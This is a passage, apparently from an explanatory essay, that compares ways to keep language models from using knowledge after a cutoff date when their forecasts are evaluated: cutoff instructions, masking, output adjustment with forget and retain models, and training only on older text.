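Jia mentions a method by Merchant and Levy (2025) that changes neither the prompt nor the training. It adjusts a model's next-token scores while the model answers, using a pair of other models, one for what it should forget and one for what it should retain. The original model's weights still contain the later knowledge, so the evaluator has to show, as with an instruction, that the adjustment stops that knowledge from influencing the answers.

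| Method | Model tested | What the evaluator can certify |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cutoff instruction | The full model | Nothing about unseen outcomes; tests can only show that it failed |
| Masking | The full model, on an altered task | That particular attempts to identify the case failed |
| Output adjustment | The full model combined with two others | Nothing from the method alone |
| Training on older text | The dated model only | That outcomes were unseen, if all the training data is correctly dated |

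Only the last method supports the argument from dates, and it does so for a model that few people would otherwise use. If DatedGPT's 2019 model correctly forecasts something about 2020, earlier text was enough to make that forecast possible. If it fails, we learn very little about what Claude Fable 5.1 could have done with the same text. Dated models can also be clean controls in before-and-after comparisons, if they are strong enough to benefit from recent knowledge.

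A developer could in principle train a much larger model with an early cutoff, but finding enough text would be an obstacle, as would the cost. A larger effort would surely find more text from before 2000 than He and colleagues did, but it would need more than 800 times as much as they found to match the size of Olmo 3's pretraining mix.
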